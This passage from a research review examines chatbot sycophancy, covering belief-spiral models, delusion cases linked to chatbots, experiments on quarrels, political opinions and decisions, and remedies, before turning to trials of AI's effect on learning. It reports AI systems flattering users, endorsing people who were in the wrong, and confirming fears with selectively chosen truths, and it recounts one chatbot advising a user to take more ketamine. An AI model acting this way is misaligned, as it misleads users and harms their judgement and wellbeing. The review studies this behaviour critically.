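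Making the chatbot stick to the truth helps but does not solve the problem. Suppose the woman says that the vaccine is dangerous. An impartial chatbot will report something alarming 40% of the time. A sycophantic but truthful chatbot can find something alarming unless both pieces of evidence point to safety, which happens 36% of the time (3/5 × 3/5). So it confirms her fear 64% of the time without saying anything false. With five pieces of evidence to choose from, it could do so 92% of the time, and with the whole internet to draw on, nearly always.

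Warning the user also helps. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how often as they talk. If it flatters her most of the time, she notices that its messages follow her opinions and stops relying on them. A chatbot that flatters her in 10 to 50% of its replies is harder to deal with, because much of what it reports is impartial and deserves some weight, and a run of agreement may mean that she is correct. Such chatbots still led forewarned users into false certainty more often than an impartial one did, though much less often than they misled trusting users. Forewarned users were at greater risk from a chatbot that flattered them with selected truths than from one that invented things, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

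In the model, half of the trusting users end up believing the truth even when the chatbot always flatters them, and users who start out more confident of the truth are less likely to stop believing it. The model therefore does not support the claim in United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* that the spiral is "structurally guaranteed" whatever the user's initial scepticism.

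Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist a chatbot that agrees with them. That seems right only for people whose sole source of information is the chatbot. The woman in the simulation never asks her doctor or her sister, and never notices that the chatbot has used the same story twice. Real people reason less well than she does, but most have other sources.

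### Delusions linked to chatbots

Some users seem to have gone through something like this. Chandra and colleagues summarise press reports about Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who started using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another user, Allan Brooks, came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. The Human Line Project, which documents such cases, had recorded almost 300, and press reports connect serious cases to at least 14 deaths and several lawsuits.

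These cases are good evidence that a chatbot can take part in a delusion, because investigators can read what the chatbot wrote in the transcripts instead of relying on the user's memory. The transcripts also show that both Torres and Brooks came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them, and carried on anyway. This fits the finding that a warning gives only partial protection, though the two men may have had reasons for carrying on that an ideal Bayesian would not share.

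The cases can't show how common such delusions are, or how many would have developed without a chatbot. ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users. If one in 10,000 of them developed a delusion each year for unrelated reasons, that would be 100,000 people, and many would probably talk to ChatGPT about what they believed. But most people who have had such an experience will never report it to a project or a newspaper, so the 300 cases could be a small fraction of the total.

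Even a well-documented case can be hard to interpret. Ketamine can make people feel detached from reality, so Torres's drug use may have contributed to his beliefs, and the chatbot seems to have contributed to his drug use. Researchers can't ethically run a trial that tries to make people delusional, but they could compare how often new delusions appear in heavy chatbot users and in similar people who rarely use chatbots. They could also check whether cases rose during the few days when OpenAI's unusually flattering version of GPT-4o was in use, though that may be too short a period for an effect to show up in hospital records.

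### Quarrels and apologies

Most people who ask a chatbot for personal advice have more ordinary problems, such as a quarrel with a flatmate. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorse what a user has done or plans to do.

Human replies to 3,027 general requests for advice endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, while the models' replies did so about 87% of the time on average. Cheng and colleagues also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate was 0% by design. The models endorsed the poster in 51% of these cases. They also endorsed the action in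 47% of 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", is easy to misread. Lee (2026) points out in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* that the gap is 49 percentage points. A rate 49% higher than the human rate of 39% would be only 58%.

The rates for general advice and for harmful acts also exclude replies that did not clearly take a side. The typical model took a side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice (29%), and when it did, it nearly always approved. A user who asked one of these models for advice would therefore usually have received neither clear approval nor clear disapproval.

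Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of their actions. Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things.

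In the imagined conflicts, people who read the endorsing reply rated themselves 1.5 to 2 points more in the right and were 1 to 1.5 points less willing to make amends. The effects in the real conflicts were smaller, at about 1 point and half a point respectively. Participants also wrote to the other person, and 75% of those with a critical chatbot apologised or admitted fault in these messages, compared with 50% of those with an agreeable one, though this analysis was exploratory. One likely reason is that the agreeable replies rarely mentioned the other person's point of view.

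People also rated the agreeable replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair".

The experiments measured adults' stated intentions minutes after a single exchange. Nobody checked whether participants later apologised or whether the friendship recovered. The average participant was 38, so the experiments can't show what happens to a 13-year-old who is still learning how to handle a quarrel.

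The study also had no group that made up its mind without AI, and it had no neutral chatbot because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. It is therefore hard to tell whether the gap arose because agreement made people more self-righteous, because criticism made them more contrite, or both.

In the imagined conflicts, there is some reason to think contrition was the better response, because a crowd of outsiders had judged the person to be at fault. In the real ones, nobody knew who was at fault, and the critical chatbot disapproved of the participants regardless, so some of them may have had nothing to apologise for. A woman whose brother keeps borrowing money without repaying it may judge the situation better after a chatbot tells her she was right to refuse him. The experiment with real conflicts shows that a chatbot's verdict affects how people see themselves, but it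 can't show that agreement made their view less accurate.

### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the groups in the first experiment. Participants discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to affirm their views, a chatbot instructed to question those views, or ordinary GPT-4o. A control group chatted about cats and dogs instead.

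People's opinions became more extreme and more certain after they talked to the affirming chatbot, and more moderate and less certain after they talked to the questioning one. Those who talked to the affirming chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People saw the affirming chatbot as unbiased and the questioning one as highly biased.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard chatbots on political attitudes. So the experiments show what a chatbot can do when instructed to flatter, but not that the products most people use were making them more extreme.

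In the last of the three experiments, Rathje and colleagues had some affirming chatbots give facts that supported the user's side, while others only told users how reasonable they were. The one-sided facts made opinions more extreme and certain, while the validation made the conversation enjoyable. This fits the number puzzle, where the choice of sequences seemed to matter more than the compliments.

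A smaller experiment found less evidence of distortion. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics and stricter moderation of social media. Each person talked to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the default model, one told to be mildly sycophantic, one told to be strongly sycophantic, and one told to put accuracy before agreement. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, and their average confidence rose by about 0.4 on a five-point scale. Neither result differed significantly between versions.

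However, people's confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and only 3.6% with the default model. This difference is only suggestive, because the overall test fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed modest effects on opinion.

### When sycophantic advice helps people decide

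Conlon and Schwardmann ran the broadest test, and their main result goes against the fear that sycophantic chatbots push people further in the direction they already lean. They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much tax someone owes, or whether to share a sum with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an AI for about three minutes before making some of the decisions, and made the others without it. Cheng and colleagues' experiment had no such comparison with decisions made without AI.

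People who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after a conversation with the AI than they did without it. The average gap between them was about 1.03 standard deviations without AI and about 0.81 after a conversation, a fall of roughly a fifth. The AI was sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the way the user was leaning. If that had pushed people further in the same direction, the gap should have grown. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked for predictions, 82% expected it to grow.

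A likely explanation is that 38% of the considerations went against the user's leaning, and some were new to the user. Suppose a man is inclined to put all his money into shares. The AI agrees that shares tend to grow faster and that he is able to wait, but it also mentions that he could lose a third of the money in a bad year. If he had not thought about that, he may invest a little less despite the encouragement. Talking to the AI also made people more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, on questions with a correct answer, such as the tax one.

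People may also correct for flattery. Someone who knows that a friend praises all her haircuts can still learn from how warmly he praises a new one. Conlon and Schwardmann show that users can correct for the slant they expect, so only unexpected slant misleads them. In line with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than those who used it less.

Making the AI more sycophantic did still cancel the benefit of its advice. Another version had instructions to help people feel confident about the way they were leaning, and 77% of the considerations it raised were supportive. With this version, the gap between the two sides was about the same as with no AI at all.

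The ordinary AI had benefits compared with no advice, but an equally well-informed and less flattering adviser might have helped people more. For questions of taste or morality, a smaller gap between people is not obviously an improvement, because people who want different things have good reason to choose differently.

The number puzzle gave a much worse result, probably because its players had no other evidence and the default chatbot seldom showed them a sequence that contradicted their guess. The 30 decisions also differ from a quarrel with a friend. Few people's self-respect depends on how they split an investment, so users had little reason to resist opposing considerations. The most worrying case is a chatbot that withholds the other side from someone who doesn't want to hear it, which describes the agreeable chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' experiments fairly well.

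### How sycophantic the newest models are

Sycophancy remains common in models from 2026. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including the leading consumer models as of September 2026. On average, every model gave more considerations supporting the user's leaning than opposing it. Sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024. The strongly flattering version in their experiment was more sycophantic than any of the 102 models.

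Gubailovsky (2026), in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports a less reassuring result. Owen Queen and a colleague at Stanford took 50 well-known quirks of language models from papers published since late 2022 and repeated the original tests on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared, but three had grown stronger, including sycophancy. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a model could keep the same balance of supporting and opposing considerations while becoming quicker to agree in the situations that the older papers tested.

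In Naveed and Fain's tests of GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from 2026, how much the model sided with users depended on the measure. On three sets of questions with two possible answers, the default model chose the answer that matched the user's stated view 72 to 80% of the time, where 50% would mean that the user's view made no difference. They also described 1,591 conflicts to the model twice, once from each side. In about a quarter of them, the model told both people that they were not in the wrong. This test can show that the model sides with whoever is speaking without anyone having to decide who was right.

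Long-term use may add to the problem. Researchers at Penn State and MIT studied 38 people who used a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks. They found that storing details about a user can make a chatbot more likely to agree during long conversations. Most experiments on sycophancy last a few minutes and begin with a chatbot that has no record of the user, so they may understate how agreeable it would be after months of use.

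### What reduces the harm

Developers could try to change the training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of openly available models, from the first stage of training to the finished product. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, while every version with later training did so at least some of the time. When the user suggested a particular alternative, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. This suggests that models give in because of how companies turn text predictors into assistants, and that companies could do this differently.

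A simpler remedy is to tell the model to put accuracy first. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini a standing instruction to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason to reconsider. They then had a simulated user argue repeatedly for a wrong answer. The default model finished with the right answer 60% of the time, and the accuracy-first version 82% of the time. Both versions had about the same general knowledge, so the improvement came from the model backing down less often.

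Changing the tone seems to do little. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, making the agreeable reply warm and human-sounding rather than neutral and machine-like did not significantly change its effect on how right people felt. Telling people the reply came from an AI rather than a person made them trust it less, but the reply affected their judgement just as much. That label is weaker than the warning in Chandra and colleagues' simulations because it doesn't mention flattery.

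Companies may also be tempted to remove the wrong part of sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people rate conversations with chatbots. They found that sycophancy had three parts, which they call uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People tended to dislike obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery, but had mixed reactions to uncritical agreement. A company that responds to complaints might therefore reduce the flattery without reducing the uncritical agreement. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, flattery was the weakest predictor of how the AI affected people's decisions, and the share of supporting arguments was the strongest. A chatbot could seem much less sycophantic and still distort judgement about as much as before.

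Users can give a chatbot less to agree with by not revealing which answer they prefer. For example, they can ask "Is my landlord allowed to keep the deposit?" instead of "My landlord can't keep the deposit, can he?" They can also ask for the best evidence against their view, or describe a quarrel from the other person's side and see whether the verdict changes. These suggestions follow from how the mechanism works, but none of the experiments here tested them as remedies. They also depend on people noticing that they have a preferred answer. Leung and Urminsky (2025), cited by Batista and Griffiths, found that people often put their own assumptions into search engine queries, such as "caffeine health risks", without realising that this narrows what they find.

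User approval is an obstacle to making assistants less sycophantic, though perhaps a smaller one than it first seems. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-flattering AI slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and Naveed and Fain's did not rate either sycophantic version above the default. So users don't appear to want more flattery than they already get. But Naveed and Fain's participants rated the accuracy-first version lower than the default, by 0.8 points out of 5 for respect, 0.6 for satisfaction and 0.5 for trust. This may be partly because of how it phrased its disagreement, which better wording could fix. A company that chose between these two versions by user ratings alone would have released the default, which gave in to wrong answers far more often.

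## Does help from AI leave learners less able on their own?

A chatbot that gives a pupil only correct answers and never flatters her could still leave her worse at maths, if she would have learned by doing the working herself. Researchers have been testing this since 2023, and some trials found losses while others found gains. Most of the difference between trials seems to come from which part of the work the AI did.

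### How a ready answer can cost someone a skill

Suppose a pupil has to work out 5/6 − 1/3. First she has to remember that she can't subtract fractions until the bottom numbers match. Psychologists call this *retrieval*, and each time she retrieves the rule, it becomes easier to recall. If she forgets it and subtracts the tops and bottoms separately, she gets 4/3. She may then notice that this is more than she started with, look for her mistake, and get 3/6, or 1/2. She has then practised both the method and checking whether an answer makes sense. If she types "answer?" into a chatbot instead, she gets 1/2 in a second without practising either.

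In 2011, the psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork called obstacles of this kind "desirable difficulties". But many difficulties don't help people learn. A pupil who doesn't know what a denominator is can stare at a fractions problem for twenty minutes, learn nothing, and end up hating fractions. A short explanation from a chatbot would let her start. So AI could improve learning or damage it, depending on which difficulties it removes.

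When students can use AI, a good mark on homework is weak evidence of what they can do on their own. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) describes a study in which AI helped undergraduates give better feedback on one another's work, but the improvement shrank once they no longer had the AI.

Relying on AI could harm a learner in several ways. She may get less practice and so do worse on problems she tries alone, which researchers can measure with test scores. She may get used to instant answers and give up sooner, even on problems she could solve. The number of problems people skip gives some idea of their persistence. She may also mistake the chatbot's ability for her own and stop studying too early. To find out whether people overestimate what they have learned, researchers can ask them to predict their scores.

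### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, a randomly chosen group had a sidebar with GPT-5, which had already been given each problem and its solution. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and they lost no money for skipping or answering incorrectly.

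On those last three problems, the people who had used AI solved 57% and skipped 20%. The comparison group solved 73% and skipped 11%.

Some of this gap, and possibly all of it, comes from how Liu, Christian and colleagues chose whom to count. They wanted to leave out people who couldn't do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who got fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems right. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass that test by copying GPT-5's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 6 of the 191 people in the AI group and 41 of the 163 in the comparison group, probably including most of that group's weakest members. If everyone dropped had scored zero, both groups would have averaged about 55%. That is an extreme assumption, but the first trial is still weak evidence on its own.

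Liu, Christian and colleagues fixed the problem in their second trial, with 667 people. Everyone first tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers used these to decide whom to exclude. They excluded similar shares of the two groups (11.7% and 12.9%). They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked solutions and removed it when the AI group lost its assistant, so both groups lost a form of help. The AI group then solved 71% of the final problems and the comparison group 77%, an effect of −0.19 standard deviations, less than half the size of the effect in the first trial. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the comparison group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .24).

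In the third trial, 201 people answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. The AI group solved 76% of the final questions and skipped 8%, while the comparison group solved 89% and skipped 1%. Both differences were statistically significant, but with about 85 people in each group, the true effect on scores could be anywhere from slight to large. Overall, there is decent evidence that scores fell and weaker evidence that persistence did.

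The damage seemed concentrated among people who asked for answers. In the second trial, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly done this solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who said they had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the comparison group.

People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so these results don't show that hints are safe and answers are harmful. The 12% who said they had ignored the AI solved 89% of the final problems, while the comparison group solved 77%, although both had worked without AI. Those who ignored it were probably better at fractions or keener from the start, in some way that three easy problems didn't reveal. Likewise, the people who asked for answers may have been less able or less interested to begin with.

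Skipped problems are also hard to interpret. Participants who had just lost the AI's help, and were paid the same whether or not they tried, may have skipped problems out of annoyance. Liu, Christian and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels slow. They expect this effect to build up, since each shortcut would make the next more attractive. But each trial lasted about 15 minutes and had no follow-up, so the effect might equally wear off within hours.

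### Losses in schools and in ten years of records

In the best-known school trial, run in 2023, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues let some Turkish high-school students use GPT-4 while they practised maths. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among about 1,000 students in the trial, those with unrestricted GPT-4 did 48% better than the comparison group during practice and 17% worse on a later exam without it. Students whose version of GPT-4 gave teacher-written hints instead of solutions avoided the loss. The much stronger models that have since replaced GPT-4 can give away answers at least as easily.

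Adults can also learn less when AI helps them with something new. In a small trial at the AI company Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code). Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, report that engineers who had an AI assistant scored substantially worse on a later test without it. Contractor and Reyes also report that Strömberg and colleagues (2026) found that AI raised students' homework scores but lowered their exam results. The losses were concentrated among students who had done their homework suspiciously quickly and well.

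To see whether anything similar is happening outside trials, Rismanchian and colleagues used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. (The publisher McGraw Hill owns ALEKS and employs four of the researchers.) They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which require her to read a plot and move things around on the screen. If students were using AI to avoid the work, they should have started to spend less time on word problems than on graph problems after ChatGPT came out.

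Over the next eleven quarters, the time students spent on word problems, relative to graph problems, fell by 27% in college, 31% in high school and 9% in middle school. It did not change detectably in fifth grade, where pupils are about ten.

Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at a placement test that decides which college maths course a student can take. Among supervised students, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 70% of students used to solve a problem, about 64% would solve it now. Among unsupervised students the odds rose by 85%, which would take the same problem to about 81%. The obvious explanation is that students let AI do their practice and then used it again on the test if nobody was watching.

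The study did not observe these students using AI, though, and its practice records and test results come from different groups of people. The estimate of the fall in supervised results is also imprecise, with a plausible range from 2% to 44%. And the two changes in test results could have separate causes. Worse reading could have lowered supervised scores on word problems, while cheating with AI raised unsupervised scores. But results on the two types of problem had followed similar trends before ChatGPT's release, which counts against this explanation. The study is good evidence that students' habits changed, and more tentative evidence that they now know less.

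### Undergraduates who learned more with ChatGPT

Contractor and Reyes thought AI might help or harm learning, and found that it helped. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write a 500-word essay on it. They randomly chose which students were allowed to use ChatGPT and other AI tools, and the rest could use only ordinary sources. Everyone then took a short test, and came back a week later to take another test and write another essay, all without AI.

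The students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test and 5.1 points higher a week later, a gain of 0.27 standard deviations each time. Their unaided essays in the second week were also better written and more relevant to the question, but not significantly better overall.

The AI group seems to have learned more because they used the time differently. They spent as long on the task as the others, but less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. They also enjoyed the task more.

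Contractor and Reyes found from the conversation logs that about half of the AI users had mostly asked for explanations and about a third had mostly had ChatGPT do the work. Those who had it do the work initially handed in essays that were 0.54 standard deviations better, but this advantage was gone a week later when they wrote alone. On the second test they were 0.19 standard deviations ahead of students without AI, while those who had asked for explanations were 0.29 ahead. These estimates are too imprecise to show that one way of using AI taught students more facts than the other. Here too, the students had chosen for themselves how to use it.

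Some of the first week's gain may be due to cheating. Students in the AI group were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules on the first test. Contractor and Reyes think this could explain up to a third of the effect measured on that test. The weakest students, judged by college grades or entrance tests, gained very little.

Students in the laboratory also had to stay for most of an hour, so they couldn't give in to the main temptation, which is to use ChatGPT to finish early. Contractor and Reyes point out that students normally decide how long to spend on an assignment, and that many use AI to save time. A student who learns 10% more per minute but studies for half as long will learn less overall.

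### AI tutors in schools

Google DeepMind tested a tutor running on its Gemini model in Sierra Leone (*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, 2026). Eight weeks of teacher-led use raised pupils' maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than they would usually gain in a year. Stronger pupils gained most. Contractor and Reyes give gains of 0.21 to 0.26 for this trial and one in Nigeria, where teachers guided after-school English classes that used Microsoft's Copilot. In both trials a teacher was in the room to keep pupils on task, so the results don't show what would happen if pupils had the same tutor at home.

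The longest trial found smaller gains. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. In each school, some grades were randomly assigned to use Khan Academy's exercises and its tutor Khanmigo, which withholds answers, in their daily remedial maths sessions. The other grades continued as usual, with teachers, worksheets and other maths software.

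Pupils in the Khanmigo grades gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more per school year, about what earlier studies would predict for Khan Academy's exercises without AI. Pupils' limited use of Khanmigo may explain why the gain was no larger. Although 96% tried it at least once, the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days she practised, and in only 17% of the sessions in which she made a mistake. Most messages were a word or two, or a click on a suggested prompt, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The trial shows that offering this kind of tutor did not harm maths scores, but it provides little evidence of how well Khanmigo teaches pupils who have real conversations with it.

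Pupils use some tutors more readily than others. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports on Goblins, a maths website with a talking cartoon version of the pupil's own teacher. Half of the 6,000 Arizona middle-schoolers with access to it solved at least two problems a week. At the end of the year, they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less. This was not a randomised trial, so the pupils who used it more may simply have been keener on maths.

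### AI tutors at university

Some of the largest gains come from tutors that lecturers built for a particular course. Oreopoulos and Low describe a Harvard trial by Kestin and colleagues (2025), in which physics students took one lesson in a well-run interactive class and another with an AI tutor made for the course. Students learned about twice as much with the tutor, as measured by a test straight after the lesson. AI tutors can also match human ones over a narrow range of material. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, an entrance test for postgraduate study, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutors.

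In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a much larger scale. University instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, mostly in subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Some built coaches that asked questions, others built simulated clients for students to interview, and most required students to attempt a problem before getting an answer. Li and colleagues randomly assigned classes to use the tools immediately or wait a term, then compared each class's exam results with those from the same course under the same instructor in earlier terms.

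Li and colleagues found that scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations when they compared classes and by 0.32 when they compared students. All the exams took place in person under supervision, so the students could not have used AI. The researchers dropped ten sets of results because the exams hadn't ruled out AI. They hadn't preregistered that decision, though it is hard to see what else they could have done. The gain is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59 in the comparison of students.

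A trial at the University of Maryland seems to point the other way. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. Half of the instructors, chosen at random, added the university's AI study assistant to their course pages. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in those with the assistant, and students took much less part in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. Across all the courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, a difference that was not significant at the 5% level. The drop was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college as for other students.

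But Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that in the original paper's figures, only about 15% of students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those opened it only once. If a similar share of students in the matched courses accounted for the whole fall, each user would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 ÷ 0.15), enough to take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. Having an official chatbot might have led students to use other AI tools more freely, which could affect people who never opened it. But it is at least as likely that the two sets of instructors, with only 15 in each, differed in how they graded or ran their courses.

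Final grades are also a poor measure of unassisted performance, because they usually include homework that students can do with AI. The Maryland trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutoring makes students less able, and better evidence that a university can provide an AI tutor and see no benefit.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | Learners | Length of AI use | What the AI did | Final measure | Effect (standard deviations) |
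|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Christian and colleagues, second trial | US adults | About 15 minutes | Gave answers on request | Fractions without AI | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues | Turkish high-school students | One term | Gave answers on request | Exam without AI | −0.19 |
| Contractor and Reyes | US undergraduates | Up to 35 minutes | Whatever the student asked | Test without AI, a week later | +0.27 |
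| Google DeepMind | Pupils in Sierra Leone | 8 weeks | Tutored in teacher-led sessions | Maths test | +0.26 |
| Oreopoulos and Low | US middle-school pupils behind in maths | Up to 2 years | Gave hints only, and pupils rarely asked | District maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| Li and colleagues | University students | One term | Mostly made students try first | Supervised exam | +0.26 to +0.32 |
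| Liu, Sweet and colleagues | US undergraduates | One term | Mostly answered directly, and few students used it | Course grade | −0.29 to −0.37 |

Age doesn't explain why some trials found gains and others found losses, because there were losses among adults, undergraduates and teenagers, and gains among undergraduates and teenagers too. The length of the trial doesn't explain it either. Results are much more trustworthy when the final test was unassisted, but trials with unassisted tests have found both gains and losses.

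The best-fitting explanation is that the results depend on whether the AI did the part of the work that the learner needed to practise. Contractor and Reyes saw the same pattern when they compared their results with 22 other estimates from 13 randomised experiments. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner, and the gains from designs in which it acted as a coach. The Turkish trial is the best evidence for this explanation because it tested both designs on the same maths course with the same underlying model.

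The same kind of help can harm learning in one subject but not in another. In the fraction trials, participants practiced by doing the sums, so a ready answer took away all of their practice. The Middlebury students had to learn facts and ideas about gene editing, a technology unfamiliar to them. If ChatGPT drafted a paragraph for them, they lost some writing practice but had more time to read about the subject, which made up most of the test. The result might have been different if Contractor and Reyes had given them a writing course.

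Li and colleagues prefer another explanation, that AI works when instructors design it for their own students. This may be part of the explanation, but it can't be enough. The Maryland instructors could choose which course materials the assistant drew on and switch it into a mode that guided students towards an answer. Only two of them ended the term with that mode on. The trial by Li and colleagues was too small to show which of its many designs worked, so we can't separate the value of an instructor's knowledge from the value of making students try first.

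The comparison group is changing too. Students assigned to go without AI in a 2023 trial probably used little of it elsewhere, but by 2026 most students had a chatbot on their phone. If a course tutor stops them asking ChatGPT for answers, it could raise their exam scores even if they would have done just as well with no AI. The tutor would still be worth having, but part of the gain would come from students no longer using AI badly.

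### Can learners be trusted to use it well?

Most learners can get either kind of help from the same chatbot, so the effect on their learning depends a lot on what they ask for. The model accompanying the Middlebury trial in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* predicts that students who care less about learning, including those who see a degree mainly as something to show employers, will hand over more of the work to AI.

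Even keen learners may ask for help too soon. Poulidis and colleagues (2025), cited by Contractor and Reyes, tested this in a roughly three-month chess course. Learners who could get AI tips whenever they liked improved by 30%, while those who got tips only at key moments chosen by the system improved by 64%. This suggests that people are not very good at judging when they need a tip, but because both groups had AI, the study doesn't show that tips on demand are worse than none.

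A tutor that refuses to give answers avoids this problem, but pupils can ignore it, as they did Khanmigo. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that "most students don't use" AI as a good tutor. One remedy is to bring the tutor in automatically when a pupil makes a mistake. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, found that AI help at that point got pupils back to a correct answer in fewer attempts. The most encouraging results on a later test came when pupils had also been required to get three answers right in a row, and even these gains were only marginally significant.

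### Do people notice how much they have learned?

A pupil who mistakenly thinks she has understood something probably won't go back and study it. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) cites an observation by Prather and colleagues (2024) that some struggling novice programmers came away from using AI with an "illusion of competence". They had working code and could easily take it as a sign that they knew how to write it.

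The Middlebury trial measured this more directly and found no sign of it on average. Students who had been allowed AI rated their knowledge no higher than the others did, although they had learned more. Both groups expected to get about 37% on the second test and averaged 51%. Students who hadn't used AI overrated it, thinking it would have raised their scores by 25 points. Those who had used it guessed about 4 points, close to the real effect of 5.

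These averages could hide overconfidence among the students who had ChatGPT do the work, since Contractor and Reyes don't report those students' predictions separately. Experience doesn't always correct people's beliefs either. In a trial by Becker and colleagues (2025), experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. People may be better or worse at judging what they have learned than at judging their speed. Few trials of AI tutors have measured this, though it would take only one extra question before the test.

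### What if the tool is always there?

This worry dates back at least to Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warned that writing would make people forgetful because they would rely on marks instead of memory. He may have been right about memory, but few people would give up writing to get it back. Calculators left many adults slower at long division, and most of them don't mind. On this view, a test without AI measures something that no longer matters much, like a test of how well accountants work without paper.

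The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers offered a deeper version of this argument in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does the same job for Otto that memory does for Inga, so he too believed that the museum was at that address before he looked it up. If they are right, a student with a dependable chatbot might count as able to do fractions. Concluding that she can't because she fails a test without it would be like hiding Otto's notebook and concluding that he doesn't know the address.

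The argument is strong for adults and for narrow tasks. An accountant who has forgotten how to do long division still knows when to divide and what the result means. Rismanchian and colleagues use this point to separate calculators from chatbots. Someone with a calculator hands over the arithmetic but still plans the solution and judges the result. If she pastes a whole word problem into a chatbot and copies the answer, she hands over the planning and judging too. Shaw and Nave (2026) call this "cognitive surrender", to distinguish it from ordinary cognitive offloading. But the difference depends on how a person uses the tool, and someone can use a chatbot as narrowly as a calculator.

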